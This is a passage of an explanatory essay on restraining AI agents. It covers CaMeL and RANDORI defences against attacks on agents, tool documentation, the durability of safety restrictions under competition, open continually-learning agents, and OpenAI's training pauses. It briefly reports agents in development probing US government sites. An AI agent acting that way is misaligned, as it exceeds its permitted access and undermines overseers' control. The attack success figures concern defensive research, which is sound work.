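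A later rerun in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) produced much worse results. Without the policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running one of the tested models. Turning the checks on stopped every attack but made the agent far less useful. RANDORI, another design in the same comparison, achieved near-perfect security without that loss of usefulness, which would be a major improvement if others can repeat the result.

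These results depend on how well the tools are documented. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any data, so it needs a description of the format of each tool's results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed extra documentation of these formats to be reasonably useful. Each set of tools only has to be documented once, so an AI accountant with five tools could easily have the documentation, but an agent connected to thousands of apps might not.

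### Whether restraint can last

A restriction protects people only while developers and users keep it, and they have most reason to abandon one that makes a product much less useful than its rivals. An owner would hardly notice a credential that expires after five minutes, unlike having to pay a clerk to retype every payment. Restrictions that reduce usefulness only a little are therefore likely to last longer than complete isolation, even if isolation would protect more.

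Freely downloadable models are harder to restrain, because anyone with enough computing power can retrain them, give them a memory and connect them to the internet. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is common, developers will release open agents with no limit on how far they can drift from the tested version. If these agents were much more capable than restricted ones, companies with closed models might feel pressure to loosen their own restrictions.

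According to the post, companies are nevertheless somewhat unlikely to give the public access to agents whose learning is both unlimited and unreadable. Without strong competition from open models, they might use such agents internally, share them with a few trusted research partners and sell frequent snapshots to everyone else. Regulators could disrupt this arrangement if they object to a large gap between internal and public systems.

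Habit may also lead developers to choose the more restrained option. Once they have built products around plain-language notes, they will use those notes to find faults and share lessons between agents. A method that stores its lessons in the weights would then have to be much better to be worth the change.

Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In October, Meta released its Muse Wonder model and claimed it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on certain legal, financial and coding tasks. Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown, and Meta's shares rose by up to 4.7% after the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. Governments compete as well. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump as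 saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

But OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models twice in three months, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It also told Condon's news agency, AP, that it expected to "hit pause" again. This is evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a setback for safety, but it is limited because both pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company, and the second lasted only 11 days. Neither pause shows that a company would accept a restriction that drove away a third of its customers.

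Offline training is a better test of restraint than a short pause because OpenAI has to accept its drawbacks for as long as the policy lasts. OpenAI explains that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, which gives it a particular reason to accept those drawbacks. In the same months, it was giving customers more access through Dots, its always-on agents. It has restricted access where its models' weights are changing and widened it for models it has already released. This is a reasonable way to avoid the worst combination, but customers who want an always-on agent that also learns their business will make that separation harder to keep.
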